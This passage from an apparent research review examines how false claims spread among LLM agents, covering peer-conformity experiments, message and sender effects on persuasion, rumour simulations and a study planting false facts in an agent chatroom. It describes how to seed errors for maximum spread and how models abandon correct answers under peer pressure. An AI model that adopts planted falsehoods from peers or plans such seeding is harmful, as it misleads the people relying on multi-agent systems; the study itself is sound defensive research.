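De Marzo and colleagues' results are also ambiguous because every peer in their design who doesn't support one opinion supports the other, and independent attempts in both directions can produce a curve that starts almost flat. Suppose some of an agent's ten peers disagree with it, each peer's attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, and the agent switches only if at least one opponent succeeds and all its supporters fail. It then switches with probability 0.03 when two peers disagree, 0.14 when five do, 0.46 when eight do and 0.97 when all ten do. Banerjee and Moghaddas avoid this problem because their remaining peers are silent, which makes their evidence against independent attempts clearer, although the persona they use complicates it in another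 way.

### Counting wrong answers

The experiments in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) have a similar problem, but they cover a wider range of models and use questions with correct answers. Each model saw seven scripted participants' answers to a question it had answered correctly alone. Some participants gave the same wrong answer and the rest gave the right one. The prompt listed bare answers, with no persona that favoured agreement. The table shows how often models switched to the wrong answer.

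| Model size (parameters) | 3 wrong peers | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion | 3.5% | 15.2% | 25.2% | 29.2% | 27.8% |
| 7 to 14 billion | 2.9% | 6.0% | 11.5% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| 27 to 72 billion | 0.3% | 1.3% | 4.3% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Up to 4 billion, reasoning first | 9.9% | 11.5% | 13.7% | 14.7% | 14.3% |

The smallest models switch to the wrong answer much more often once it has a majority. Seven wrong peers caused a switch 27.8 per cent of the time. If each peer had the same independent chance of causing a switch, three would succeed about 13 per cent of the time, but the observed figure is 3.5 per cent. The largest models switched much less often, but three wrong peers still had far less than three sevenths of the effect of seven.

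Asking the small models to reason before answering removed most of this threshold. They switched less often when a large majority of peers gave the wrong answer and more often when only a minority did, which made the curve much flatter. Banerjee and Moghaddas allowed no reasoning before the decision, and De Marzo and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum in models that offered it. The S-shaped curve may therefore arise partly because the models answered immediately, which would make it less relevant to agents that reason at length before acting.

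In the table, models in the small and medium groups switched slightly less often when all seven peers were wrong than when six were, which the general threshold model does not allow. The difference is largest for Qwen2.5-7B, which switched 9.6 percentage points more often when one peer dissented. Soffer and colleagues found no significant change on average across the twelve models, so this is not a general pattern. Still, for some models a seventh wrong peer seems to make switching less likely, perhaps because unanimity looks suspicious or because a dissenter draws attention to the disputed answer.

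All these experiments represent peers only by their votes. They leave out the arguments that can make one agent persuasive in a one-to-one conversation, and the natural exchanges that produced the exposure curves from Moltbook, a social network for agents.

### From a measured curve to a group

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, tested how readily agents change their answers. They told Gemini 1.5 Flash its previous yes-or-no answer to a question and the percentages of its ten peers who agreed and disagreed, then asked for a final answer that took the peers into account. They used 45 questions on green energy, vaccination and responsible AI, with 30 repetitions of each condition. The likelihood of switching followed an S-shaped curve as disagreement increased, but the curves' positions varied widely. Gemini usually needed more than 70 per cent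 disagreement before it switched, whereas GPT-4o-mini switched at 40 to 50 per cent, so a disagreeing minority could be enough.

The threshold also depended on the direction of the change, so a model with a single threshold for each topic could not fit both directions. For questions about attitudes, Gemini changed from yes to no at 63 per cent disagreement and from no to yes at 93 per cent. For questions about values, it changed from yes to no at 85 per cent and from no to yes at 63 per cent.

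These measurements can predict what a group will do. In one simulation, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 100 fully connected Gemini agents a yes-or-no question. On this question, an agent's threshold was 55 per cent disagreement for leaving yes and 95 per cent for leaving no. When 80 agents started with yes and 20 with no, each no agent faced 81 per cent disagreement and each yes agent faced 20 per cent. Both figures are below the relevant thresholds, so neither side should switch, and none of the ten runs reached consensus. When 80 started with no and 20 with yes, each yes agent faced 81 per cent disagreement, which is above the 55 per cent threshold, so the minority should switch. All ten runs reached consensus. The thresholds, measured on single agents, account for both outcomes without refitting.

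Banerjee and Moghaddas also placed their agents in networks. Each network had thirty agents with six neighbours on average, and 12 per cent of the agents believed a forecast of 36°C at the start. At each step, the prompt stated the share of an undecided agent's neighbours who believed the forecast, as a number out of ten, and the agent adopted it with the probability that the model gave. On average, the forecast reached 67 per cent of agents in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours tend to be neighbours of each other, and 43 per cent in randomly rewired ones. Centola and Macy's theory predicts this advantage for complex contagion. Clustered networks also had the higher share with Mistral (83 against 65 per cent) and with commuting times (62 against 48 per cent).

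The difference is largest where spreading can either take off or fail. Banerjee and Moghaddas chose 36°C because it lay in that range. Almost every run ended in wide adoption at more plausible temperatures, and almost none did at very implausible ones. Near the transition between these outcomes, identical starting conditions led to a large or a small cascade.

Although each step called a live model, the simulation was in effect a classical model with a measured f. The agents never read each other's messages, and the same number of believing peers always gave the same adoption probability. Converting neighbours into a number out of ten also assumed that agents respond to the share of neighbours who believe, so one believer among three neighbours had the same effect as two among six. The network results therefore show what follows from the measured curve, but they do not separately test how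 communicating agents behave.

The threshold in the simulation is also less sharp than it appears, because an undecided agent drew a new decision at each of 15 steps. An agent with a constant 10 per cent chance of adopting per step would have a 79 per cent chance of adopting by the end. In the general threshold model, an agent draws its threshold only once, so waiting longer with the same peers makes no difference.

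### Are agents easier to convert than people?

Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, gave five language models two choice tasks that people had already completed. One task was about supporting energy policies, and the other was about switching to a new messaging app. Each option came with a list of features and the percentage of peers who had already chosen it. Each agent's prompt included the demographic profile of a human participant, with 277 profiles for the policy task and 284 for the app task.

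Feng and colleagues estimated three quantities from the choices: U₀, the value of keeping things as they are; U, the value of the new option's features; and γ, the additional value if everyone else has adopted. The threshold is the share of adopters at which the new option becomes as attractive as the old one,

τ = (U₀ − U) / γ.

If U₀ − U is 1 and γ is 4, the threshold is 25 per cent. Doubling γ halves the threshold. In both tasks, all five models had lower average thresholds than people, and this result held under several changes to the prompts. The formula assumes that influence rises in proportion to the share of adopters, so the experiment estimates the agents' thresholds but doesn't test whether the agents follow a threshold rule.

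To estimate the effect on diffusion, Feng and colleagues placed human and agent thresholds in 18 friendship networks from American schools, with 25 to 1,877 nodes. They seeded each spread with 1 per cent of the nodes. When GPT-3.5 agents replaced 20 per cent of the people and the seeds were random, support for the energy policies rose by a factor of 1.14 and adoption of the apps by 2.22. These are predictions from estimated thresholds, since no person or agent in the simulations responded to another.

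Low thresholds also make simple and complex contagion harder to distinguish. With a threshold of 10 per cent, an agent with ten neighbours will adopt a claim once one of them has. In a sparse network, agents that respond to the share of adopting peers can therefore still adopt a claim from a single contact.

### Consensus that outlasts the pressure

In the SIS model, agents drop a claim at a constant rate δ. On a connected network, the usual mean-field equation then leads to the same long-run level from any starting point above zero. An S-shaped curve can make the outcome depend on the group's history, because the same agents have more peers supporting a view when the group already agrees on it than when the group is divided.

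De Marzo and colleagues derived when this happens. In a large, fully connected group, the average opinion settles where m = tanh[c(m + h)]. If c is greater than 1, a consensus against the agents' own leaning can survive as long as the size of h stays below

√(1 − 1/c) − (1/c) artanh √(1 − 1/c).

For c = 2, this limit is about 0.27. An agent with h = 0.2 picks its preferred opinion 69 per cent of the time when its peers are evenly divided. But if nearly everyone in a group of such agents starts with the other opinion, only about 6 per cent support the preferred one once the group settles. At h = 0.3, which is above the limit, a group with the same start moves back to the preferred opinion.

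To test the prediction, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random opinion pairs for each of the nine models and started groups with 95 per cent of agents on the less favoured side. The calculated limit separated the pairs whose groups stayed on that side from those whose groups moved back to the favoured one. They also added agents that never changed their opinion, then later removed them. On gender self-identification against biological sex classification, 35 such agents moved a group of 50 Gemma agents to the side it would not otherwise have chosen, and the group stayed there after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. The agents had no memory and their prompts didn't include their own current opinions, so the groups that stayed did so entirely because of what the agents saw of each other.

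Banerjee and Moghaddas found that beliefs persisted when they used a different prompt. They told each agent that it believed the forecast, told it how many peers still did, and asked whether it would maintain or abandon the belief. In groups of 30, they raised the share of permanent believers from zero to 40 per cent and then lowered it back to zero. Groups that reached consensus kept it as the share fell, even for the implausible forecast of 45°C. Groups needed more pressure to adopt less plausible claims, but did not abandon them more easily.

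The experiment shows that a false consensus doesn't fade just because its original supporters have left. How well the consensus would withstand a correction is untested, because no agent in these groups ever learned the actual temperature, consulted a weather service or heard an argument against the forecast.

### No single critical mass

If the group's history matters, a small committed minority might overturn an established consensus. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this in a naming game. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter and gain points if their choices match. They remember only their last few games, and their instructions do not mention a wider group. Populations of 24 agents nevertheless settled on a shared letter and kept it. The researchers then introduced agents that always chose a different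 letter.

The critical mass, the smallest committed share that converted everyone else, ranged from 2 per cent in one Llama 3 population to 67 per cent in a Llama 2 population. It depended on the model and on which letter the minority promoted. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker convention with no committed agents. Ashery and colleagues cite human experiments that support a 25 per cent threshold, but no single threshold holds for agents in general. *Indirect tipping* (2026) finds that outcomes become more predictable as populations grow from 100 to 10,000 agents, and that the critical mass approaches the mean-field prediction in large populations. Small teams are further from that limit.

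The naming game also produced an order effect. A Llama 3.1 agent had played two games, one in which it chose Q and its partner chose M, and one with the choices reversed. It then chose M with probability 0.85 if its partner had chosen M in the more recent game, and 0.55 if its partner had chosen Q. The general threshold model excludes such order effects. The naming game rewards matching, which makes a partner's latest choice a sensible guide, so the effect may well be weaker for factual claims.

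### When two seeds do more than their separate effects

An S-shaped curve also changes how to find the most dangerous starting points, or seeds, for an error. Kempe and colleagues' 63 per cent guarantee for choosing seeds one at a time relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a seed never adds more to the expected spread when other seeds are in place than it would without them.

The reviewer with the S-shaped rule adopts an error with probability 0.05 after one endorsement and 0.50 after two. If the coder and the tester do not read each other's messages, a seed in either one alone gives 1.05 expected adopters, and seeds in both give 2.50. The tester therefore adds 1.05 expected adopters as the only seed but 1.45 once the coder has the error. With independent attempts at β = 0.3, the tester adds 1.30 as the only seed and 1.21 after the coder. The two rules give almost the same expected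 total with both seeds, 2.50 and 2.51, but only independent attempts give diminishing returns.

The failure can be serious if many agents read the same two colleagues. Suppose ten reviewers with the S-shaped rule read both the coder and the tester. Two assistants elsewhere in the network each have one reader, who adopts an error with probability 0.9 after a single endorsement. Seeding an error in either the coder or the tester gives 1.5 expected adopters, while seeding it in either assistant gives 1.9. Choosing seeds one at a time therefore selects both assistants, for a total of 3.8. Seeding the coder and the tester together would give 7, so the method achieves only 54 per cent of the best spread.

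If a claim is so plausible, or the readers so credulous, that one endorsement is usually enough, returns diminish again and the method becomes more reliable. But if a claim needs support from several peers, a developer who plants an error in one agent at a time would rank the two assistants as the greatest risks and miss the most damaging pair.

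## Does it matter what a message says and who sends it?

The independent cascade model gives each link a probability before the spread begins, and that probability doesn't depend on the message's content. This is reasonable for a disease, because infection doesn't depend on a person's evaluation of the virus, but an agent reads a message before it answers. If the planner in the five-agent team writes only "use pandas 2", the coder has little to assess apart from the planner's authority. If the planner adds that version 1 lacks a function the project needs, the coder may find the reason convincing or know it is false.

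### How far one dissenting peer moves an answer

*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) measured how one model responds to a single opposing message from another. The study used seven open-weight models and three tasks, each with two possible labels: judging whether a statement is positive or negative, answering a commonsense question with yes or no, and deciding whether a comment is sarcastic. In round one, two models separately labelled the same text and explained their choices. In round two, one model (the judge) saw its own label and explanation next to the opposing label and explanation from the other (the peer), then labelled the text again.

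Each round ran ten times per text. The influence score is the rise in the probability that the judge chooses the peer's label after reading the peer's message. If a judge working alone never calls a comment sarcastic but does so in eight of ten runs after reading the message, the score is 0.8. Most scores were above 0.5. The table gives the average scores for sarcasm and excludes pairs in which both agents ran on the same model.

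| Judge | Peer: Gemma-27B | Peer: gpt-oss-20b | Peer: Llama-70B | Peer: Qwen-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-27B | – | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.19 | – | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Llama-70B | 0.64 | 0.58 | – | 0.53 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.13 | – |

The scores depended more on the listener (the judge) than on the speaker (the peer). Across all three tasks, the judges' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.10 for the peers. When a small and a large model from the Gemma or Llama family disagreed, the small one was at least as persuasive.

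The independent cascade model can represent this variation because it gives each direction of a link its own probability. Each pair of models may need to be measured separately, since multiplying a number for the receiver by a number for the sender gives the wrong result for at least one pair. With Gemma-27B as the judge, Llama-70B is about nine tenths as persuasive as gpt-oss-20b. If the same ratio held against Qwen-72B, Llama-70B would score about 0.47, but it scores 0.13.

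One number per link is still not enough if the claims vary. When Gemma-27B and Llama-70B each gave a consistent label but disagreed about sarcasm, Gemma-27B's score for moving Llama-70B was 0.87 towards one label and 0.33 towards the other.

### Certainty gives little protection

Laustsen and colleagues found that models that answered more consistently in round one tended to be more susceptible to conversion in round two, with a rank correlation of 0.61. Gemma-27B, the most susceptible judge, gave the same label in all ten runs for 98 per cent of the sarcasm texts.

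Ten identical answers are a crude measure of confidence, though. A model that chooses an answer with probability 0.99 gives it ten times in a row 90 per cent of the time, so it usually looks the same as a model with a probability of 0.9999. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, instead calculated confidence from the model's output scores. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy, disagreed. With its first answer hidden, Gemma nearly always switched below a certain confidence and seldom above it. The confidence at which it switched half the time was 0.77 when the other model's stated accuracy was 50 per cent, 0.92 when it was 60 per cent and 0.96 when it was 70 per cent. Ten repeated answers could not reliably distinguish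 a confidence of 0.92 from one of 0.96.

### Backfire

Laustsen and colleagues report that the judge moved away from the peer's label in about 15 per cent of exchanges on sarcasm, 12 per cent on commonsense questions and 7 per cent on sentiment. For some pairs, the figure was more than 40 per cent. For example, a judge that calls a comment sarcastic in four of ten runs alone might never call it sarcastic after reading a peer's argument that it is.

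No value of β can reproduce this, because a failed attempt in a cascade model never makes the target less likely to adopt. The general threshold model has the same restriction. Suppose the reviewer adopts the pandas error with probability 0.5 after reading the coder's message alone, and with probability 0.4 after also reading the tester's. The formula for the tester's chance of success after the coder has failed gives (0.4 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −0.2, which is not a probability. With such a reviewer, blocking the tester's false message would make the error more likely to spread. Kempe and colleagues' guarantee for choosing seeds would also no longer apply.

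Greater confidence does not by itself contradict the models, however. If the reviewer would never have asserted the error on its own, its probability of adoption is already zero, so a peer's message cannot lower it. The reviewer may become harder for the next colleague to persuade, but the general cascade model permits that as long as the total probability of adoption doesn't fall. In Laustsen and colleagues' disagreements, backfire could register only if the judge had chosen the peer's label at least once in round one. The judge might therefore have adopted the label without any peer in these cases, which the classical models also exclude. Such cases were rare for some models. Qwen-72B, the judge with the strongest backfire, gave mixed labels to only 5 per cent of the sarcasm texts. The scores give rare and common combinations of starting labels equal weight, so they do not show how much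 backfire to expect in ordinary use.

The peer may not be the cause of the backfire either. In round two, the judge also saw one of its own earlier answers, always one that opposed the peer. Kumaran and colleagues found that seeing its earlier answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21, while opposing advice lowered that confidence by 0.48. Laustsen and colleagues did not test a judge that saw its own answer without a peer's. When they removed the earlier answer from the prompt, Qwen-72B's average backfire against Llama-70B shrank from −0.58 to −0.03, and the influence score rose from 0.13 to 0.76. Most of this backfire therefore depended on Qwen-72B seeing its own earlier answer. Llama-70B's backfire against Qwen-72B hardly changed, from −0.27 to −0.23, so this explanation does not fit every model.

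Chance also produces some apparent backfire. If a judge's true probability of giving the peer's label stays at one half, its second set of ten answers will contain that label less often than its first set 41 per cent of the time. But every model except gpt-oss-20b tended to end round two with nearly unanimous answers, which chance alone would not produce.

Experiments with repeated messages give more direct evidence. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) inserted the line "The answer is X" between two attempts at a question, where X was a wrong option and the line was attributed to no speaker. In a test on two models, one such line overturned 91.6 per cent of correct answers, and six identical lines overturned 74.7 per cent. If each line were an independent attempt to change the answer, adding lines could only raise the probability of a change. The probability did rise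 when differently named speakers each gave the wrong answer once, from 51.3 per cent with one speaker to 62.7 per cent with six. A fall seems more likely when the message is repeated word for word, perhaps because six copies of a sentence look like a fault in the prompt.

### The answer and the argument

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, separated a peer's conclusion from its reasons by giving agents either the peer's bare answer or its reasoning with the final answer removed. They measured how much each changed the log odds of the peer's answer against the agent's own, compared with a prompt that contained no peer. For Qwen3.5-9B, the bare answer added 0.59 and the reasoning 1.31. An agent that started evenly divided would choose the peer's answer 64 per cent of the time after the bare answer and 79 per cent after the reasoning. On Qwen, the two effects added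 up almost exactly to the effect of the whole message. The whole message had more effect than that sum on Llama and less on Gemma.

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept a wrong answer fixed and changed only how a single peer presented it. The table shows how often each model adopted the answer.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
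| Bare answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer with a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Answer with generic text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer with plausible wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Hao and colleagues selected questions on which GPT-4o had looked susceptible, so the general level of its figures means little, but the differences between rows are more informative. Plausible wrong reasoning was the most effective message for all three models, but generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the answer and DeepSeek less likely. A modeller therefore can't use one set of persuasiveness scores for every receiver.

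A message can persuade without containing a good argument. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, found that models persuaded others 46 per cent of the time without showing their reasoning and 66 per cent of the time with it. The rate was 62 per cent with meaningless padding of the same length and 71 per cent when the conclusion was repeated. Substituting another model's reasoning on the same question reduced the rate to 32 per cent, so content still mattered. Laustsen and colleagues swapped the labels and explanations of gpt-oss-20b and Llama-70B between the roles of judge and peer, and found that both models gave more weight to gpt-oss-20b's text in either role. Length may also explain part of this result, because gpt-oss-20b's explanations averaged 23 words and Llama-70B's averaged 7.

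### The sender

Earlier experiments showed that a description of the source can shift an adoption curve. Batra and colleagues isolated the sender's effect more strictly by keeping the text identical and changing only its label. Presenting a peer's response as the agent's own earlier response raised the log odds of its answer by 0.75 to 1.30, depending on the model, while moving the response elsewhere in the prompt changed them by at most about 0.03. Giving the peer a strong track record instead of a poor one added 0.56 to 1.91. Describing the peer as a professor instead of a member of the public added only 0.01 to 0.79.

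Yet a message can change a model's answer even with no sender. In Hu and Qu's main experiment, on six models with up to 9 billion parameters, six unattributed lines asserting a wrong answer overturned 66.5 per cent of correct answers. Attributing the lines to numbered people lowered this to 57.4 per cent, while attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4 per cent. Asking the model to check its answer overturned only 10.3 per cent. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) gives the source more weight, concluding that who is said to hold a belief can matter more than the information in it. The two results are compatible if a name alone adds little and a sign of expertise adds more. The effect of unattributed lines is hard to fit into a cascade model because it doesn't belong to any link between agents. An error in a shared file could mislead the coder just as a colleague's message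 could.

### Selective agreement or sycophancy?

Cau and Pansanella (2025) argue in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* that agents do not simply agree with whatever they read. In their simulated debates, agents favoured opinions more agreeable to the way the discussion was framed. Logical fallacies also influenced them, so their selectivity does not imply careful reasoning. If agents were purely sycophantic, β would hardly depend on the claim, and a fixed number per link might be adequate.

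It is less clear whether agents favour true claims. Hao and colleagues compared GPT-4o agents after adjusting for how many peers supported each agent's first answer. When agents saw only their peers' answers, and these included the correct one, 33 per cent of initially wrong agents adopted it, while 24 per cent of initially correct agents adopted a wrong answer. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) finds instead that agents are more easily misled than corrected. In Hu and Qu's experiment, unattributed assertions had similar effects in both directions, correcting 63.1 per cent of wrong answers and overturning 66.5 per cent of correct ones. Some models may therefore favour the truth on some questions, but a modeller cannot assume this. The tendency is also hard to strengthen. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a comparison of 23 models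 in which measures against wrong peers generally made models less receptive to correct ones.

In Hao and colleagues' control condition, agents reconsidered their answers without any peer information. On questions where the agents disagreed, 37 per cent of answers still changed. A modeller who counted every change after a message as transmission would therefore overestimate β.

### Making β depend on the message

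A defender of cascade models can accept most of this and make β a function of the message, the sender and the receiver. Once the message is fixed, every link has a number again, and the methods of Kempe and colleagues apply. *Predicting Cascading Failures with a Hyperparametric Diffusion Model* (2024) already works this way: each link has a list of features, and one small set of parameters, shared by all the links, turns the features into probabilities. For agents, a simple version would be

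log[β / (1 − β)] = a(receiver) + b(sender) + c · x(message),

where x lists features such as the message's length, its plausibility to the receiver and whether it gives reasons, and c lists their weights. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) offers some encouragement, since classical opinion models captured the behaviour of groups of different language models that varied in susceptibility.

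The shared formula could greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Estimating one probability near one half to within 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 100 trials. A five-agent mesh has 20 directed links, so testing each link separately takes about 2,000 trials for one claim and 200,000 for a hundred claims. Observing whole cascades instead of testing links does not avoid the problem. *Network Inference and Influence Maximization from Samples* (2021) proves that a certain number of observed cascades is enough to estimate every link, but that number quadruples when the permitted error is halved. With the shared formula, a trial on one link also helps to estimate the others. Seven models form 42 ordered pairs of different models but need only 14 values of a and b.

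The formula needs so few weights only if the effects add up, and the experiments show several exceptions: Qwen-72B is unusually resistant to Llama-70B, DeepSeek reacts to generic text, and answers and reasons combine differently in different models. If each of the 42 pairs responded in its own way to five message features, the formula would need 210 weights. It also cannot represent backfire, because it always gives a β between 0 and 1.

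The remaining question is whether such a function would work for a new claim. Hao and colleagues come closest to testing this. They predicted whether an agent would adopt one of its peers' answers, using information available before the agent saw those answers. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen adopter ranks above a randomly chosen non-adopter, for which guessing gives 0.5. Their model reached 0.80 for adoption of any kind but only 0.66 for switches from a correct answer to a wrong one.

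Harmful switches are easier to predict for someone who plants a false claim as a test, because they know it is false. Among agents that had answered correctly and kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, the AUC for predicting harmful switches was 0.78. Measures of peer pressure alone, such as the size of the largest group behind one wrong answer, did equally well, so much of the predictive power came from the kind of count that threshold models already use. These predictions covered only answers sent without arguments. AUC also measures only how well predictions rank cases, while a cascade model needs probabilities.

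Forecasting a whole cascade is also difficult because the later messages do not exist before the run. The operator can read the planner's message in advance and estimate its β for the coder, but cannot do the same for the message the coder will write to the reviewer.

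## What happened in simulations of rumours and planted false facts?

Simulating a whole group of agents produces the later messages, which nobody can read in advance. Some researchers use the agents as stand-ins for people on social media, and their results matter only if agents respond to rumours as people do. Others study risks to the group of agents itself, for example that all its members might come to rely on a planted false fact. These agents need not resemble people, but the set-up should resemble how developers use agents in practice.

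Most of these studies don't test a cascade model, which would require fitting one to the same runs and comparing its predictions with what the agents did. They show that spread varies with the network, the claim and the instructions, which is consistent with every cascade model. Some of the published figures still allow a rough check.

### Rumours among simulated people

In *Large Language Model-driven Multi-Agent Simulation for News Diffusion Under Different Network Structures*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated about 300 agents linked as friends, each with an age, a gender and a personality. Over seven simulated days, GPT-3.5 determined whether each agent that had received a false political story shared it with its friends. An agent could share the story only once. The story spread fastest in scale-free networks, where a few agents have very many friends, and slowest in networks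 of tight clusters joined by a few brokers.

This is what a cascade model would predict, but the design made any other result unlikely. In the basic version, the prompt contained the agent's persona and the story, but not how many friends had shared it. The model ran at temperature 0, where the same prompt nearly always produces the same reply. Each agent's answer was therefore practically fixed before the story arrived, and the network determined who received it. Even if GPT-3.5 responds strongly to agreement among friends, these runs could not have shown it. Li and colleagues also excluded runs in which the first agent declined to share, so their curves overstate how far a typical story would travel.

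They then tested two interventions that began once the story had reached 10 per cent of agents. Blocking well-connected agents with open or extraverted personalities reduced sharing in all three types of network. Announcing that the story was false reduced it in random and clustered networks, but not significantly in scale-free ones. A modeller who knew the agents' fixed answers could forecast the effect of blocking by deleting the blocked agents and retracing the links. The announcement changes the prompt and may therefore change the answers, so the modeller would need a new measurement to know its effect.

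In *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*, Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025) gave each GPT-4o-mini agent a history of its own and its friends' posts. At each of 500 steps, one agent read its history, wrote a post and stated which of four rumours it believed. The share of agents affected ranged from none to 83 per cent, depending on the network, the personas, who started the rumour and who posted most. A rumour about a living dinosaur in Yellowstone spread easily, while most agents rejected rumours about history or engineering. All four spread widely when they started with the best-connected agents and those agents also posted most often.

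Much of this variation may have little to do with transmission. The researchers partly set the agents' susceptibility by specifying in the personas how willing agents were to accept and spread rumours. Every prompt also included the complete list of rumours, so an agent could declare belief in a rumour that none of its friends had posted. In the basic cascade and threshold models, only seeds can adopt a rumour before any of their friends do.

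Hu and colleagues did not fit a cascade model to their results, though doing so would have been an interesting test. Rumours reached up to half the agents in a network with four friends per agent, and spread least in a Facebook network with almost twenty. If each believing friend had an independent chance of convincing an agent, rumours would tend to spread further in the denser network, because each agent hears from more believers. They can spread further in the sparser network if agents believe a rumour once a certain share of their friends do, since each friend is a larger share of the total. The result fits this threshold model somewhat better, but the networks also differed in size and clustering.

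Belief grew almost linearly with time, and some agents dropped a rumour after accepting it. Hu and colleagues attribute these reversals to new posts from other agents. Some reversals could have happened simply because agents reconsidered, since Hao and colleagues found that reconsidering alone changes many answers.

Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, studied how a story's content changes as agents repeatedly rewrite it. A GPT-4o agent with one of 21 personas rewrote a news article, another agent with the same persona rewrote the result, and so on for 30 steps. After each step, a separate model checked whether the text still gave the correct answers to ten factual questions. Averaged over the steps, the number of lost answers ranged from almost none to about ten, depending on the persona and the article.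 The "young parent" persona lost 5.5 on average, while personas such as medical experts and investigative journalists lost fewer than two.

Maurya and colleagues call an average loss above three "propaganda", but their score treats a fact left out for brevity the same as a fact replaced by a lie. No agent had to decide whether it believed the article, and every agent passed on its version, so the experiment gives no transmission probability to compare with a cascade model.

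### How closely do the stand-ins resemble people?

In *LLMs are Introvert*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared agents with Reddit users in discussions of three events. They criticise the SIR model as too simple for social media, but they did not fit it to the Reddit data, so their results do not show that agents predict spread better than SIR does. The agents matched users' stances (support, neutral or oppose) with an F1 score of 0.63, where 1 is perfect. Over time, the simulated groups became less diverse and slightly more biased than the real ones.

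In a separate test, 200 people and 200 agents said how they would react to incidents such as being left out of a party. The agents gave fewer extreme answers than the people did, and their answers to different questions were much more strongly correlated. Zhang and colleagues then redesigned the agents, adding social memory and explicit steps for interpreting a situation and choosing a goal. This raised the stance score to 0.75 and cut the error in the group's average attitude from 0.108 to 0.052. The error in diversity fell only from 0.087 to 0.082.

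A forecast can be badly wrong if it leaves out the differences between individuals, even when it gets the average right. In Granovetter's example, a crowd of 100 people riots because their thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99. If everyone had the average threshold of 49.5, nobody would start the riot.

Simulations can also misrepresent how people's traits relate to their behaviour. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, used three surveys on false claims about health, climate change and pandemic politics, with 377 to 708 respondents each. They gave language models each respondent's profile, including attitudes, demographic details and a description of the people the respondent talks to, and had the models answer the same questions. The models' answers correlated modestly with the respondents' answers.

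Among the human respondents, the correlation between believing a claim and being willing to share it was 0.61 for health, 0.42 for climate and 0.34 for politics. The correlation was consistently stronger in the models' answers. A simulation with such agents would have too few who share a story they doubt and too few who believe a story but don't share it. Unlike the humans' answers, the models' answers also depended heavily on attitudes and habits and very little on the respondent's personal network.

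That is awkward for simulations of social influence, though the models only read descriptions of a respondent's contacts and received no messages from those contacts. Feng and colleagues estimated lower thresholds for agents, which suggests that agents may react too strongly when they see what their peers chose. A simulated person could therefore underreact to a description of its social circle yet overreact to the posts it sees.

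Agents do sometimes reproduce human patterns closely. In *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse* (2026), agents were given profiles of different groups in the climate debate, and the groups' ranking by susceptibility nearly matched the human data, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But a correct ranking is not enough to forecast spread, because agents that were three times too credulous in every group would still produce the same ranking. If each believer tells ten new people and 5 per cent of them accept the rumour, each believer produces 0.5 new believers on average and the rumour dies out. If 15 per cent accept it, each produces 1.5 and the number of new believers can grow.

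### False facts in a chatroom

When the agents themselves are at risk, it does not matter how closely they resemble people. *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, put five agents in a chatroom where everyone could read every message. One agent, the seed, held a false fact. The researchers used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 1,000 facts from each of two datasets. After three rounds, the other agents gave the false answer in 22 to 51 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Deliberately toxic falsehoods spread less, reaching 10 to 18 per cent.

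Ju and colleagues did not fit a cascade model, but one of their side experiments gives a value to try for β, the transmission probability. When they told a single Llama 3 8B agent the false answer, it repeated that answer 76 per cent of the time. In the chatroom, the Llama seed gave the false answer in about 80 per cent of cases. If the seed made one attempt per agent in those cases, about 0.80 × 0.76 = 61 per cent of the others should have adopted the falsehood, even without counting later rounds or newly converted agents. Only 38 per cent did, so a transmission probability measured with one message in a prompt greatly overpredicted spread in a conversation.

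The other agents' knowledge probably explains part of the gap, because the true answer can spread too. A Vicuna seed gave the false answer 99 per cent of the time when alone, 63 per cent in a group of five and 51 per cent in a group of ten. Neither the independent cascade model nor the SIS model, with its constant recovery rate, allows group size to affect the seed in this way.

As the group grew, the false answer's share among the other Vicuna agents fell from 46 per cent with one such agent to 29 per cent with nine. This is also the opposite of what a model of independent attempts predicts, because in a chatroom where everyone reads everyone, each additional agent creates more routes by which the error can arrive. The fall fits a rule in which adoption depends on the share of peers who endorse the falsehood, since a single seed is a smaller part of a larger group.

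The order of speaking mattered as well. The table shows how often the other agents gave the false answer.

| Seed's turn in each round | Vicuna 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
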